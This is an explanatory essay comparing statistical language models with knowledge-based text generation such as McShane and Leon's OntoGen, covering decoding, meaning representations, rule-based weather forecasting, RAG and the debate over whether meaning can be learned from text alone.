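# Knowledge-based and statistical natural language generation: what fluent text does and does not show about language in AI

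## The claim that fluent text does not solve the language problem

In natural language generation (NLG), a computer produces text or speech in a human language. In natural language understanding (NLU), it works out what a text means. Researchers have built two broad kinds of generator. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. A knowledge-based generator starts from an explicit, human-readable representation of the meaning it is to express, then looks for words to fit it.

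Knowledge-based and statistical generation are both old ideas. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) traces word prediction to Claude Shannon's work around 1950. Symbolic methods, which include knowledge-based generation, dominated from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Statistical methods then returned, and since 2019 the field has moved almost entirely to language models that answer typed requests.

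These models now write very well, but Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg, cognitive scientists at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, are prominent among those who deny that this solves the problem of language in AI. They argue that the models do not understand what they write, and they propose returning to meaning as the starting point.

### Two orders of work

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again. The probability of a complete text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

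p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The network supplies only probabilities, so generating text also requires a rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It gives the same output whenever the context is the same, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that the text is generic and often repetitive. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Each odd token is unlikely, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so odd choices come up often enough to produce strange sentences.

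The usual compromise is temperature. Before applying softmax, the program divides every score u by a number τ:

p(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words.

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
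| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unmodified. Greedy decoding would pick *all* here, and a low temperature comes close to doing the same, while a high one makes the choice nearly random. Every column comes from the same four scores, so temperature changes how often less likely words are chosen but adds nothing to what the network has learned. Some suppliers no longer let users control it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

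At no point in this loop does the program have to write down what the text is going to say. (Whether the network works out something of the kind internally is a matter for experiment.)

Knowledge-based generation starts with content specification, or deciding what meaning to convey, which McShane and Leon call the prerequisite in *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage Explainable Cognitive Systems*. In their design, a software agent first decides what to convey, then whether to use language at all, since a nod is sometimes enough, and only then which words to use. For example, the meaning might be that a particular man fastened a particular painting to a particular wall at 9:02 one morning. The record of that meaning contains a type of event, its participants and a time, but no English verb, so the agent can still choose *attached*, *fixed* or *secured*. According to McShane and Leon, most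 dialogue systems skip content specification entirely and predict the most likely reply to the previous turn.

### What the critics charge

The written version of the claim is in McShane and Leon's *Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* (2021), a conference paper that they circulated again in January 2022. They start from the premise that AI needs human-level language processing, which includes both understanding (NLU) and generation (NLG). The rest of their argument depends on this definition of the language problem, under which a machine would have to both understand and produce language as well as a person does.

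McShane and Leon write that the successes of large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Switch-C have led people to think that fluent generation means the language problem is solved. In a footnote, they stress that this impression is "widespread" and "popular", because specialists have studied generation since the earliest days of AI. The paper is therefore mainly correcting public opinion, and a researcher could accept that correction but disagree with McShane and Leon about what to build instead.

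McShane and Leon make three criticisms of language models. The first is that the models do not understand what they generate, which results in repetitive text, "word-modeling failures" such as fires burning under water, and erratic changes of topic. The second is that the models have difficulty producing text relevant to their situation, because their main source of context is typically the dialogue so far. The third is that they cannot explain their decisions, which leads people to distrust them. McShane and Leon also cite Bender and colleagues (2021) on the environmental and ethical concerns that large models raise, but those concerns do not bear on whether a model understands anything.

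The errors listed under the charge of no understanding come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It reported "repetitive text, world modeling failures" and "unnatural topic switching", in the same order and with the same example of fires under water. McShane and Leon credit the list to the GPT-2 team's work of 2019. The accompanying technical paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues' *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has no such list in its main text. It does report related errors in GPT-2's summaries of news stories, such as confusion over how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

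McShane and Leon's critique has "word" where OpenAI's announcement has "world". The example, a fire on the sea bed, shows that "word" is a slip, because a sentence about such a fire can be grammatical but gets the physics wrong. The difference matters for the argument. A failure to model words would mean that GPT-2 was bad at producing fluent text, and it was conspicuously good at that. OpenAI was conceding that a system could handle words well and still get the world wrong, which supports McShane and Leon's case better than their own wording does.

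OpenAI also acknowledged in its announcement that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that even on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can use everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, against more than 92% for people. OpenAI treated these weaknesses as a subject for further research and expected performance on language tasks to rise with more data and computing power, while McShane and Leon took them as symptoms of a missing faculty. The dispute is testable because the two readings lead to different predictions about later models.

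### The argument in five premises

McShane and Leon do not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Fluency shows only that a text is well formed and plausible.
2. Solving the language problem requires understanding.
3. Language models lack understanding, as their failures show.
4. The failures come from the lack of explicit meaning representations.
5. Knowledge-based generation has such representations and so avoids the failures.

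Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support the negative conclusion, that fluent text does not settle whether a machine has solved the language problem. Adding premise 3 supports a stronger negative claim, that language models have not solved it. The positive conclusion, that the knowledge-based route is better, depends on premises 4 and 5.

Either conclusion could be true without the other. Fluent text might not show that a system understands language, and knowledge-based systems might still be too expensive to build for more than a few narrow subjects. Even if language models do understand text, a hospital might prefer a generator whose every statement its staff can trace to a stored fact.

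Premise 1, on the limits of fluency, is the safest of the five. For *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), the scientist Gary Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences to complete. It wrote that someone who grew up in Rome spoke fluent Italian, which is sensible, but that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English and someone from Cleveland spoke fluent Spanish. It also put the total at five when one trophy was added to two on a table. The sentences about Rome and Hamburg are equally fluent, so fluency does not distinguish the likely one from the unlikely one. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by substituting patterns in what people typed, is an earlier example. It drew users into very personal conversations, although its mechanism was very simple.

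Marcus quotes a serious reply to his view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told *The New Yorker* that a machine's ability to predict the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. The argument has some force, because a model needs a fact about literature to continue "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" correctly. Jurafsky and Martin use this sentence to show what prediction can teach. Marcus answered that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Shakespeare's first audience, for example, presumably did not expect the comparison to a summer's day but still understood it.

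Sutskever's reply does not refute premise 1, though, because it is about perfect prediction, and the fluency that premise 1 describes falls far short of that. Someone who is impressed by current models because their answers are correct needs a different rebuttal, since premise 1 only addresses fluency.

Premise 2 follows from the definition. If the language problem includes human-level NLU, solving it requires understanding in the sense of recovering what texts mean. But "understanding" can also mean a particular way of recovering that meaning, and premise 3 means something very different depending on which sense is intended.

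If understanding is an ability, tests can measure it, failures are evidence against it, and a model that stops failing has gained some of it. But McShane often speaks as if understanding means computing an explicit meaning, in which case no test score can show that a language model has it. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language* (2021), she said that the statistical approach in effect substitutes words for their meanings. In TechTalks' *Why neural networks aren't fit for natural language understanding*, a review of her book with Nirenburg, she gave GPT-3 as an example of a system that can look intelligent with no idea of what is going on.

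On that view, the underwater fires only illustrate a verdict that must rest on other, largely philosophical grounds. The paper with Leon makes a stronger claim, that the lack of understanding *results in* the errors. If so, a model that no longer makes the errors is at least some evidence that the lack has shrunk.

The list of failures describes GPT-2, a model from February 2019, and the newest models the paper names are from 2020 and 2021. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest models now have many trillions of parameters. According to Jurafsky and Martin, predicting web text is now only the first of four stages of training. Developers then train the model on instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses of which one is preferred, and finally on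 problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, to improve its reasoning.

In 2021, a reader of the TechTalks review tested GPT-3 with questions that included McShane and Nirenburg's stock example of ambiguity, "I made her duck", and got mixed results. GPT-3 answered that she ate the duck when told that the scene was a kitchen, and that she ducked behind a tree when told that it was the woods. But when asked what a child was holding after Elaine had poked the child with a stick, it answered a baseball bat. A handful of questions from one reader prove very little, but the answers do not look like those of a system with no access to context.

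Language models have improved greatly since then. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that critics dismissed the early models as "autocomplete on steroids", but that current ones often appear to understand language, and the world it describes, in a deep and humanlike way. Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Jurafsky and Martin report that machine translation, which has to preserve a meaning while changing all the words, sometimes equals or beats professional translators. They also report that current models tend not to ask for clarification, and so act on wrong guesses about what the user wants. This weakness now gives McShane's premise 3 better support than GPT-2's fires do.

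Premise 4 is a claim about causes, and the GPT-2 work already offered a rival explanation in model capacity. The full-sized model answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, but that was 5.3 times as many as the smallest version, although nobody had given the larger model an explicit representation of meaning. Radford and colleagues inferred that capacity had been a major factor in the poor performance of such systems. The rule for picking tokens also partly explains repetition. For summaries, Radford and colleagues drew at random from the two most likely tokens at each step because this produced less repetition than greedy decoding. If errors shrink when developers change the size, the training or the picking rule without changing the representations, then the absence of explicit representations cannot be the whole cause, though it might still account for the errors that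 remain.

On premise 5, McShane and Leon write that their approach "avoids these pitfalls", and the design makes this plausible. A program that explicitly represents what it is about to say can check the idea before choosing any words, and can reject it if, for example, its store of concepts rules out fire under water. But the program can only catch errors covered by the knowledge people have given it. The approach was also mostly a prospect in 2021. McShane and Leon called their generator nascent and the work early, and TechTalks noted that many of the designs in the book had no working system behind them, which McShane attributed to a shortage of funding for knowledge-based research. The generator had not yet written freely on open subjects, so it had had little opportunity to wander off topic. The claim therefore compares a design with the observed faults of a running system, GPT-2.

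McShane and Leon saw a role for machine learning. Their agents already used it for preprocessing and syntactic analysis, and they had hoped that a language model could choose the most natural of several paraphrases in a given context. They reported that the models then available were not configured for this. The later book by McShane, Nirenburg and English, *Agents in the Long Game of AI*, argues for hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with knowledge-based processing.

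## How a knowledge-based system turns a meaning into a sentence

McShane and Leon's generator, OntoGen, began as a thesis project. Leon (2020) describes in *Ontogen* a program that produces text from meaning representations for OntoAgent. OntoAgent is a cognitive architecture, a general design for a software agent that perceives, remembers, reasons and acts.

OntoGen runs only after the agent has decided what to convey and chosen to use words. An agent that wants to answer yes to a question might say "Yes", "Uh-huh" or "I sure did" (McShane, English and Nirenburg, 2022, *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*).

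### The starting point

*Language Generation for Broad-Coverage, Explainable Cognitive Systems* uses the example of a man who fastened a painting to a wall at 9:02. The input to OntoGen is a text meaning representation, a set of records (frames) with named slots. One frame describes the event, and others describe the man, the painting and the wall. The number in a frame's name identifies an individual, so FASTEN-18 is one act of fastening and HUMAN-104 is one person in the agent's memory.

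| Slot in FASTEN-18 | Filler | What the ontology allows there |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT (who did it) | HUMAN-104 | a human |
| THEME (what he fastened) | PICTURE-7 | a physical object |
| DESTINATION (what he fastened it to) | WALL-40 | typically a place, otherwise a physical object |
| DATE and CLOCK-TIME | 05.01.2021, 09:02 | not part of the published excerpt |

The names in capitals are labels for concepts, though they look like English words. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues warn in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (2026) that concept names do not regularly follow English usage.

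The limits in the right-hand column come from the ontology, an inventory of about 9,000 concepts with an average of 16 properties each. A concept inherits the properties of the more general concepts above it, so people did not have to write every limit separately. Every concept under DEVICE, for example, inherits the information that devices are typically made of metal and can contain physical objects.

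These limits rule out some nonsense, such as a painting fastening Tom to a wall, because only a human can fill the AGENT slot. But walls and paintings are both physical objects, so the excerpt for FASTEN would also allow Tom to fasten the wall to the painting. To reject that, the system would need more knowledge, perhaps about relative size or about which things stay put.

Tom's name is stored in the agent's episodic memory, not in the meaning representation. Episodic memory holds facts about particular people, things and past events. The entry for HUMAN-104 gives his name as Tom and his gender as male, and lists everything the agent knows he has done, including FASTEN-18.

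The last component is the lexicon, which holds about 30,000 word senses. The entry for "fix", in the sense of attaching one thing to another, has a grammatical part and a semantic part, and numbered variables link the two.

| Grammatical half | Semantic half |
|---|---|
| the verb "fix" | FASTEN |
| subject | AGENT |
| direct object | THEME |
| the preposition "to" | no separate meaning |
| the noun after "to" | DESTINATION |

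The agent uses this entry from the left column to the right when it reads "He fixed the bookshelf to the wall", and in the reverse direction when it writes. The entry also lists "attach", "fasten" and "secure" as synonyms, so the lexicon's builders don't have to write the same information four times.

### Collecting words and throwing most of them out

OntoGen first collects far more words than it needs. For each frame, it searches the lexicon for every sense whose semantic half has the same main concept as the frame. For FASTEN, it finds "fix", but also "moor" and "skewer", because the lexicon defines mooring as fastening a vessel with an anchor and skewering as fastening something with a skewer. For PICTURE, which McShane and Leon also label PAINTING, it finds "painting", "picture", "cityscape", "landscape" and "graffiti".

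This happens because the builders chose to store the meaning of mooring as FASTEN with extra conditions rather than give it a concept of its own. Nirenburg and colleagues show the same technique with "bake", which expresses the concept PREPARE-FOOD when the food is a baked good and the instrument is an oven. The technique keeps the ontology smaller but produces some irrelevant search results.

The program also has to find words for descriptions. If a painting has an aesthetic value of 0.8 in the representation, the program looks for adjectives that can express that value, such as "pretty", "lovely" and "attractive".

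Next, the program works out how to refer to each person and thing. If a frame stands for the speaker or the hearer, the program keeps only the forms of "I" or "you". A third person already introduced in the conversation could be "he", "Tom", "my neighbour" or something else, and at this stage the program only removes pronouns with the wrong features, such as a singular pronoun for a group. An object already under discussion gets a pronoun or "the", while a single object new to the conversation gets "a" or "an". In the example, the painting is new and the wall is familiar, so the program produces "a painting" and "the wall".

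The rule for articles needs exceptions. McShane, English and Nirenburg discuss the sentence "Our local pool was closed because the filter was broken". Nobody has mentioned a filter before, but English uses "the" because the listener knows that pools have filters. They raise the example as a problem for programs that read, but programs that write have to handle it too. A program following the simple rule would write "a filter". To choose "the", it would have to check the ontology for a link between pools and their parts.

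OntoGen then forms every combination of the words it has collected, with one word sense per concept. Even in this small example, three verbs and five nouns give 15 combinations if the words for Tom and the wall stay fixed.

The program rejects most of these words because their meanings do not match the representation. "Moor" requires the thing fastened to be a vessel, and a painting is not one. "Skewer" requires a skewer, which the representation does not contain. "Landscape" requires a painting of countryside, "cityscape" a painting of a city, and "graffiti" an illegal painting on the outside of a building. Tom's painting might be a landscape, but the program rejects the word because the representation does not specify what the painting depicts.

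This step best supports the critics' case because, before building a sentence, the system discards any word that would add unsupported information. A language model has no equivalent step in its basic loop, which selects between "landscape" and "painting" by probability alone. However, the safeguard depends on correct lexicon entries, and it checks words only against the meaning representation. If the agent wrongly believes that Tom fastened the painting, OntoGen will say that he did.

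When several words pass, the program gives a bonus to the more specific one. "Fix" could describe tying up a ship, since a ship is a physical object, but "moor" applies much more narrowly to ships and gets a higher score. "Landscape" would also earn a large bonus if the representation mentioned countryside. McShane and Leon write that further scoring rules were still under development.

Two combinations remain for Tom, "fix" with "painting" and "fix" with "picture", and the program now checks them for grammar. "Fix" needs a subject, a direct object and a phrase with "to", and the representation can supply all three. It may not supply what other verbs need. For example, the lexicon has one sense of "walk" for "I am walking" and another for "I am walking the dog", and the program can use the second only if the representation includes a dog (or something like it). The check also blocks phrases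 such as "blue it", because a pronoun cannot normally take an adjective in front of it.

Finally, OntoGen copies the surviving combinations for each synonym of "fix". Four verbs and two nouns now give eight ways to report what Tom did.

Requests show how the same machinery handles tone. The concept REQUEST-ACTION has a value for politeness and another for refusal opportunity, which is how much room the speaker leaves the hearer to say no. Both run from 0 to 1. The lexicon has many dozens of constructions for making requests, and each has its own pair of values:

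| Construction | Politeness | Refusal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| It might be a good idea for you to … | 1 | 1 |
| I would really appreciate it if you would … | 1 | 0.5 |
| Could you please …? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a bare command followed by "dammit!" | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants to be fairly polite and to leave a fair amount of room for refusal puts 0.8 in both slots, which "Could you please" matches exactly. McShane and Leon accept that people could quibble over the numbers. How the agent arrives at 0.8 is a harder question. It has to judge the situation and the person it is talking to, and it does this during content specification, before OntoGen starts work.

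### From a set of words to a sentence

The surviving combinations are still only sets of word senses. The program makes a sentence from "secure", "Tom", "painting" and "wall" by going back to the entry for "fix", whose grammar "secure" shares. That entry supplies the order of subject, verb, direct object and prepositional phrase, as well as the word "to", which was not in the set. The articles come from the earlier work on reference, and the past tense from the time in the meaning representation.

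OntoGen passes this information to SimpleNLG, a software library that Albert Gatt and Ehud Reiter published in 2009. SimpleNLG uses each word's part of speech and grammatical function to put it in the correct form. It can turn "secure" into "secured", form possessives and questions, or switch a clause to the passive. It needs no information about paintings or walls, and McShane and Leon note that they could replace it with another package.

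The result is a sentence such as "Tom secured a painting to the wall", in which only the past tense reflects the date and clock time. In McShane and Leon's slides for the paper, the sample output begins with "Tom secures the painting to the wall" and includes versions with "fastens" or "fixes" as the verb and "picture" as the noun. Every version is in the present tense and has "the" before "painting" or "picture". These sentences are grammatical, but a listener who had never heard of the painting would find "the" odd, and the present tense does not suit a report of something that happened at 9:02 on a past date.

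SimpleNLG returns one sentence for each candidate it receives, so the program has to pick one. McShane and Leon show why this is hard with a two-sentence story about a boy named Johnny who jumps onto his grandmother's couch, hears the springs snap and realises that he has broken it. A generator could get every fact right and still repeat Johnny's name in each clause, write "the couch of his grandmother", or end with "it has been broken by him", and nothing in the ontology marks those versions as wrong.

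They had hoped to have a language model make this choice. They wanted to give a model like GPT-3 a list of options for each sentence in a text and get back the best sequence, but they found no off-the-shelf tool that would do it.

The obstacle seems to have been a lack of tools more than a problem of principle. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a program could score each sequence of options and keep the one with the highest score. It would have to correct for length, because every additional token multiplies the score by a number below one, which favours short sentences. The number of sequences also grows fast. With eight options per sentence, a five-sentence text has 32,768 versions. But neither difficulty shows that a model that predicts words is unsuited to choosing between ready-made sentences.

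Without a language model, McShane and Leon planned to choose wording by knowledge-based criteria, the most concrete being frequency. An artificial agent should sound normal, so it should avoid "I request that you", which people use only in very formal settings. They intended to count such constructions automatically in a billion-word corpus of American English. They expected this to work for multiword constructions but not for single words, because a count for "fix" would not separate its meanings. They had no results to report on how best to choose wording.

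### Where the practice meanings came from

Developing a generator requires many varied meanings for it to express. In a finished agent, these come from the agent's own reasoning, but OntoAgent's applications each covered a small subject and could supply only a few. Writing meaning representations by hand is slow. McShane and Leon found a third source in OntoAgent's language analyser, which reads text.

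The analyser takes an ordinary sentence, such as "Tom secured a painting to the wall", and produces a meaning representation with notes on which word and lexicon entry each part came from. OntoGen's developers delete those notes and give the rest to OntoGen as if it came from the agent's own reasoning. This works because reading and writing in OntoAgent use almost the same kind of representation.

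The method lets the developers try OntoGen on any text that the analyser can handle. They could check its output against the original sentence, which is one acceptable answer, but they do not report doing so. The method also means that a human writer has already selected and shaped the meanings OntoGen is given.

For example, the representation that comes from reading the sentence includes Tom's name because the writer used it. When the agent reasons for itself, it has only HUMAN-104 and has to choose between "Tom", "he" and "my neighbour". McShane and Leon say the agent "will not magically know" which is best, and they make this problem their first priority once the basic system works. The agent also has to choose a level of detail. When it reads a text containing "bank", the writer has already chosen that word over "building" and "thing", and the analyser passes that choice on.

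The bonus for "moor" may also depend on the representation having been made from a sentence. The rule that excludes "skewer" when there is no skewer should also exclude "moor" when there is no anchor. A representation made from the sentence "They moored the ship" would probably include an anchor, carried over from the lexicon entry for "moor". If an agent only saw people tie up a ship, its representation might have no anchor, and the rule would then exclude "moor", the best verb.

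McShane and Leon describe this as a strategy for research and development, not for running an application. It is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it postpones content specification, the step they say most dialogue systems wrongly skip. Good results on practice inputs would show that OntoGen can put a meaning into words, but not that an agent can decide what is worth saying.

### From simple inputs to working robots

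The 2021 version of OntoGen could process simple inputs as far as a list of candidate sentences. Later work put OntoAgent's text generator into robots. *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024) lists a "semantically-oriented text generator" as part of a system that controls a simulated ground vehicle and a drone, but does not test the generator separately.

A fuller account followed a year later in *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025), which describes a robot that assists a ship's mechanic called Daniel, both in simulation and with a real robot arm on a table. When Daniel mentions that an engine is overheating, the robot infers that he wants to fix the problem and that its own role is to help diagnose it. It therefore searches its ontology for causes of overheating and finds two, a blocked pipe and a faulty thermostat. It then builds a meaning representation with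 the two as alternatives, each with a confidence of 0.5, and the generator turns this into an English sentence.

So in this case the agent did work out for itself what to say. Its later remarks come from its plans in much the same way. When Daniel asks for a new thermostat, the robot makes a plan to fetch one and finds that it lacks information about some of the thermostat's features. Its ontology contains a plan for filling such gaps by asking a teammate, so it asks Daniel. In another demonstration, two robots search a simulated apartment for lost keys, and the one that finds them reports this in different words to the other robot and to the human.

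These are examples of content specification on a very small scale. The builders had given the robot scripts for the events it would take part in, and it had only two possible causes to choose from. A robot with a thousand relevant facts would also have to decide which ones to leave out.

The 2025 system also uses a language model to choose the best of several candidate utterances in context, a task that McShane and Leon could not give to one in 2021. Oruganti and colleagues call this task "semantically vacuous" because all the candidates already have the right meaning. This description understates the task's importance, because the choices that McShane and Leon wanted help with in 2021 included verb tenses and how to refer to people, which can affect what a listener understands. For example, if two men have been working on the engine, "he replaced it" may be correct but still mislead Daniel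 about who did the work.

There is still little evidence on how well the generator writes. Oruganti and colleagues evaluate the robots qualitatively, by demonstrating the two systems and explaining what happened at each step. They consider benchmarks and controlled comparisons infeasible because few existing systems are directly comparable. That is a fair point about the whole robot, but it applies less to the generator. People could rate its sentences for accuracy and naturalness, or compare them with sentences a language model produces from the same meaning representations.

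Oruganti and colleagues describe OntoAgent's understanding and generation of language as "best-in-class", but two demonstrations cannot establish this. They plan to compare their system with large neural models on hallucination rates, efficiency and reliability. They refer readers to *Agents in the Long Game of AI*, the 2024 book by McShane and colleagues, for a full account of the architecture.

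### Generating a weather forecast by rule

Other researchers have built generators with explicit content for decades, mostly for much narrower purposes. The main tradition is data-to-text, in which a program puts structured data into words. A weather forecasting system of this kind went into regular use in 1992.

Reiter (2024), in *Natural Language Generation*, explains the method with a system that his company, Arria, built for the Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, in 2014. The aim was to write separate forecasts for 5,000 places, far more than human forecasters could manage. The input was a table of predicted temperatures, wind speeds, chances of rain and so on for each place at different times. One forecast for Heathrow Airport included the words "Staying dry, but becoming cloudier from early evening". Reiter gives a rough account of how rules lead from the table to that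 sentence:

| Stage | What it does | In the Heathrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Signal analysis | finds patterns in the data | the chance of rain is below 5% throughout |
| Data interpretation | works out what the patterns mean for the reader | it will be a dry day |
| Document planning | selects, orders and links the points to make | contrast the dry weather with the increase in cloud |
| Microplanning | chooses the words and phrasing | use "staying dry", and express the contrast with "but" |
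| Surface realisation | makes the text grammatical | give "Staying" a capital letter |

The first stage usually relies on standard methods for detecting patterns, and the last on an existing package such as SimpleNLG. Most of the rule-writing is for the stages in between. The interpretation stage can involve reasoning about the subject. Reiter's *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?* gives the example of a medical system that detects a slow rise in a patient's temperature and infers a possible infection.

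The first three stages, ending with document planning, determine what the program will say. This is content specification, the part that OntoGen's practice inputs leave out. Data-to-text systems can do it because the task is so restricted. The designers know that the input will always be a table of weather data and that the reader wants to know whether to take an umbrella. They would write different rules for pilots, who need wind speeds at several altitudes.

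### Narrow systems and broad coverage

OntoGen and the Heathrow system can use the same package for the last step, but they need very different knowledge before it. The Heathrow system can use a rule that turns a low chance of rain into "dry" without having a concept of rain or any way to work out that rain makes streets wet. OntoAgent's lexicon and ontology are meant to cover any subject, so the entry for "fix" has to work for bookshelves, paintings and anything else people attach to things.

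Choosing words is also easier in a narrow system. Sivaprasad, Sundararajan and Howcroft (2026), in *RAG as a collapsed NLG pipeline*, describe SumTime, which writes wind forecasts for offshore work. Its developers drew its rules from forecasts by human experts. The rules use "backing" for a wind that shifts anticlockwise and "veering" for one that shifts clockwise, and they always express a certain time in the data as "by midnight". The program doesn't need to choose among dozens of phrasings, because its readers expect the standard one.

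McShane and Leon argue that systems like these will not scale up, because they work by leaving out most of the difficulties of language. Ambiguity, paraphrase and reference hardly arise in a wind forecast, so a program built to write one has no methods for handling them. This seems right about reusing the rules, since adding more verbs for wind to SumTime would not enable it to hold a conversation.

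Reiter reports difficulties even within a single subject. A sports report might mention a goal, a player's form, a winning streak and the state of the league. The rules for each may be simple, but the text has to read well with any combination of them, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. He also says developers often have fewer than ten sample texts to learn from, so they fill the gaps by consulting experts and users.

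A program that writes weather forecasts does not need to scale to conversation. Rule-based programs remain in wide use for simple forecasts, and Reiter values them because developers control exactly what they do and can test and audit the results. A system with broad coverage needs more knowledge, and building that knowledge is worthwhile only if it makes the next application easier to build. McShane and Leon plan for each new agent to supply its own narrow content and reuse OntoGen for the wording. The two robot demonstrations fit that plan, although they come from the same laboratory and share much of their design.

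The five stages also help us think about language models. Reiter points out that a neural network that goes straight from weather data to a forecast must still determine which patterns matter and which to mention, even if nobody can see where in the network this happens. Developers can move some of these decisions outside the network, for example by using rules to find the main points and a language model to put them into words.

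Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does something similar with documents. A program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Sivaprasad and colleagues compare the search to document planning and the model's writing to surface realisation, with the developer's written instructions somewhere in between. They have not tested this conceptual comparison experimentally, but it does point to a weakness in RAG. SimpleNLG can only arrange the words it receives, but a language model may also draw on what it learned in training, even when that conflicts with the passages. The search can also return a poor match when the collection contains no good one, and the model has no built-in way to reject it.

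## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

People supply the meanings in a knowledge-based generator when they write its ontology and lexicon, whereas a language model learns only from text, at least in the first stage of its training. If text alone can never teach a system what words mean, then premise 3 of the critics' argument (that language models lack understanding) is true however well the models write. The computational linguists Bender and Koller make the best-known case that meaning can't be learned from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020).

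### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression, in their account, means working out i from e. For "Open the window!", the form is three words, and the intent concerns a real window.

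Linguists also speak of conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. The hearer may need more than this to work out what the speaker intends. In Herbert Clark's example "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the hearer has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws the same distinction, using the terms "linguistic meaning" and "speaker meaning".

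Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it picks out. *Ontological Semantics and the Study of Meaning*, a chapter of Nirenburg and Raskin's 2004 book on the theory behind OntoAgent, distinguishes reference from meaning with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "Morning star" and "evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus. So even a proof that reference cannot be learned from text might leave open whether meaning can.

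*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. A speaker with formal competence knows that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and judging other people's states of mind.

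The evidence for this split comes from the human brain. Mahowald and colleagues describe a network of areas, usually on the left side, that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their language and can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the brain do not show that language and thought develop separately in a person. That seems right, but the distinction is useful for machines even if people acquire both abilities together. (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) asks whether the networks themselves contain a similar division.)

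Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models had largely mastered the formal side of English. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates a grammatical sentence above a similar ungrammatical one, a model trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence was uneven. Models could form sentences such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could fail to draw inferences from them, such as concluding that the semantics is better when told that the syntax is better.

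That verdict covers models up to GPT-4. Its finding that formal reasoning was one of the weak areas is out of date, because AI systems have since won olympiad medals. Mahowald and colleagues had already noticed that developers were relying less on word prediction alone and more on human feedback and added modules.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller's argument has three premises:

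- Language models learn from form alone.
- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
- Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

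The octopus does well at small talk because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar exchanges. A may accept this reply, but only because A assumes that a person meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but the octopus cannot help.

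Text can supply much of the information that the octopus lacks about the bear. The octopus has overheard two people chatting about their days, but a language model has been trained on accounts by people who have met bears, sharpened sticks and been in danger. Good advice for A is itself text, and an adviser can give it without seeing the bear, as B would have to. Bender and Koller put a question like A's to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" The failure of one small model from 2019 could not show whether a model that had learned more from text would fail too.

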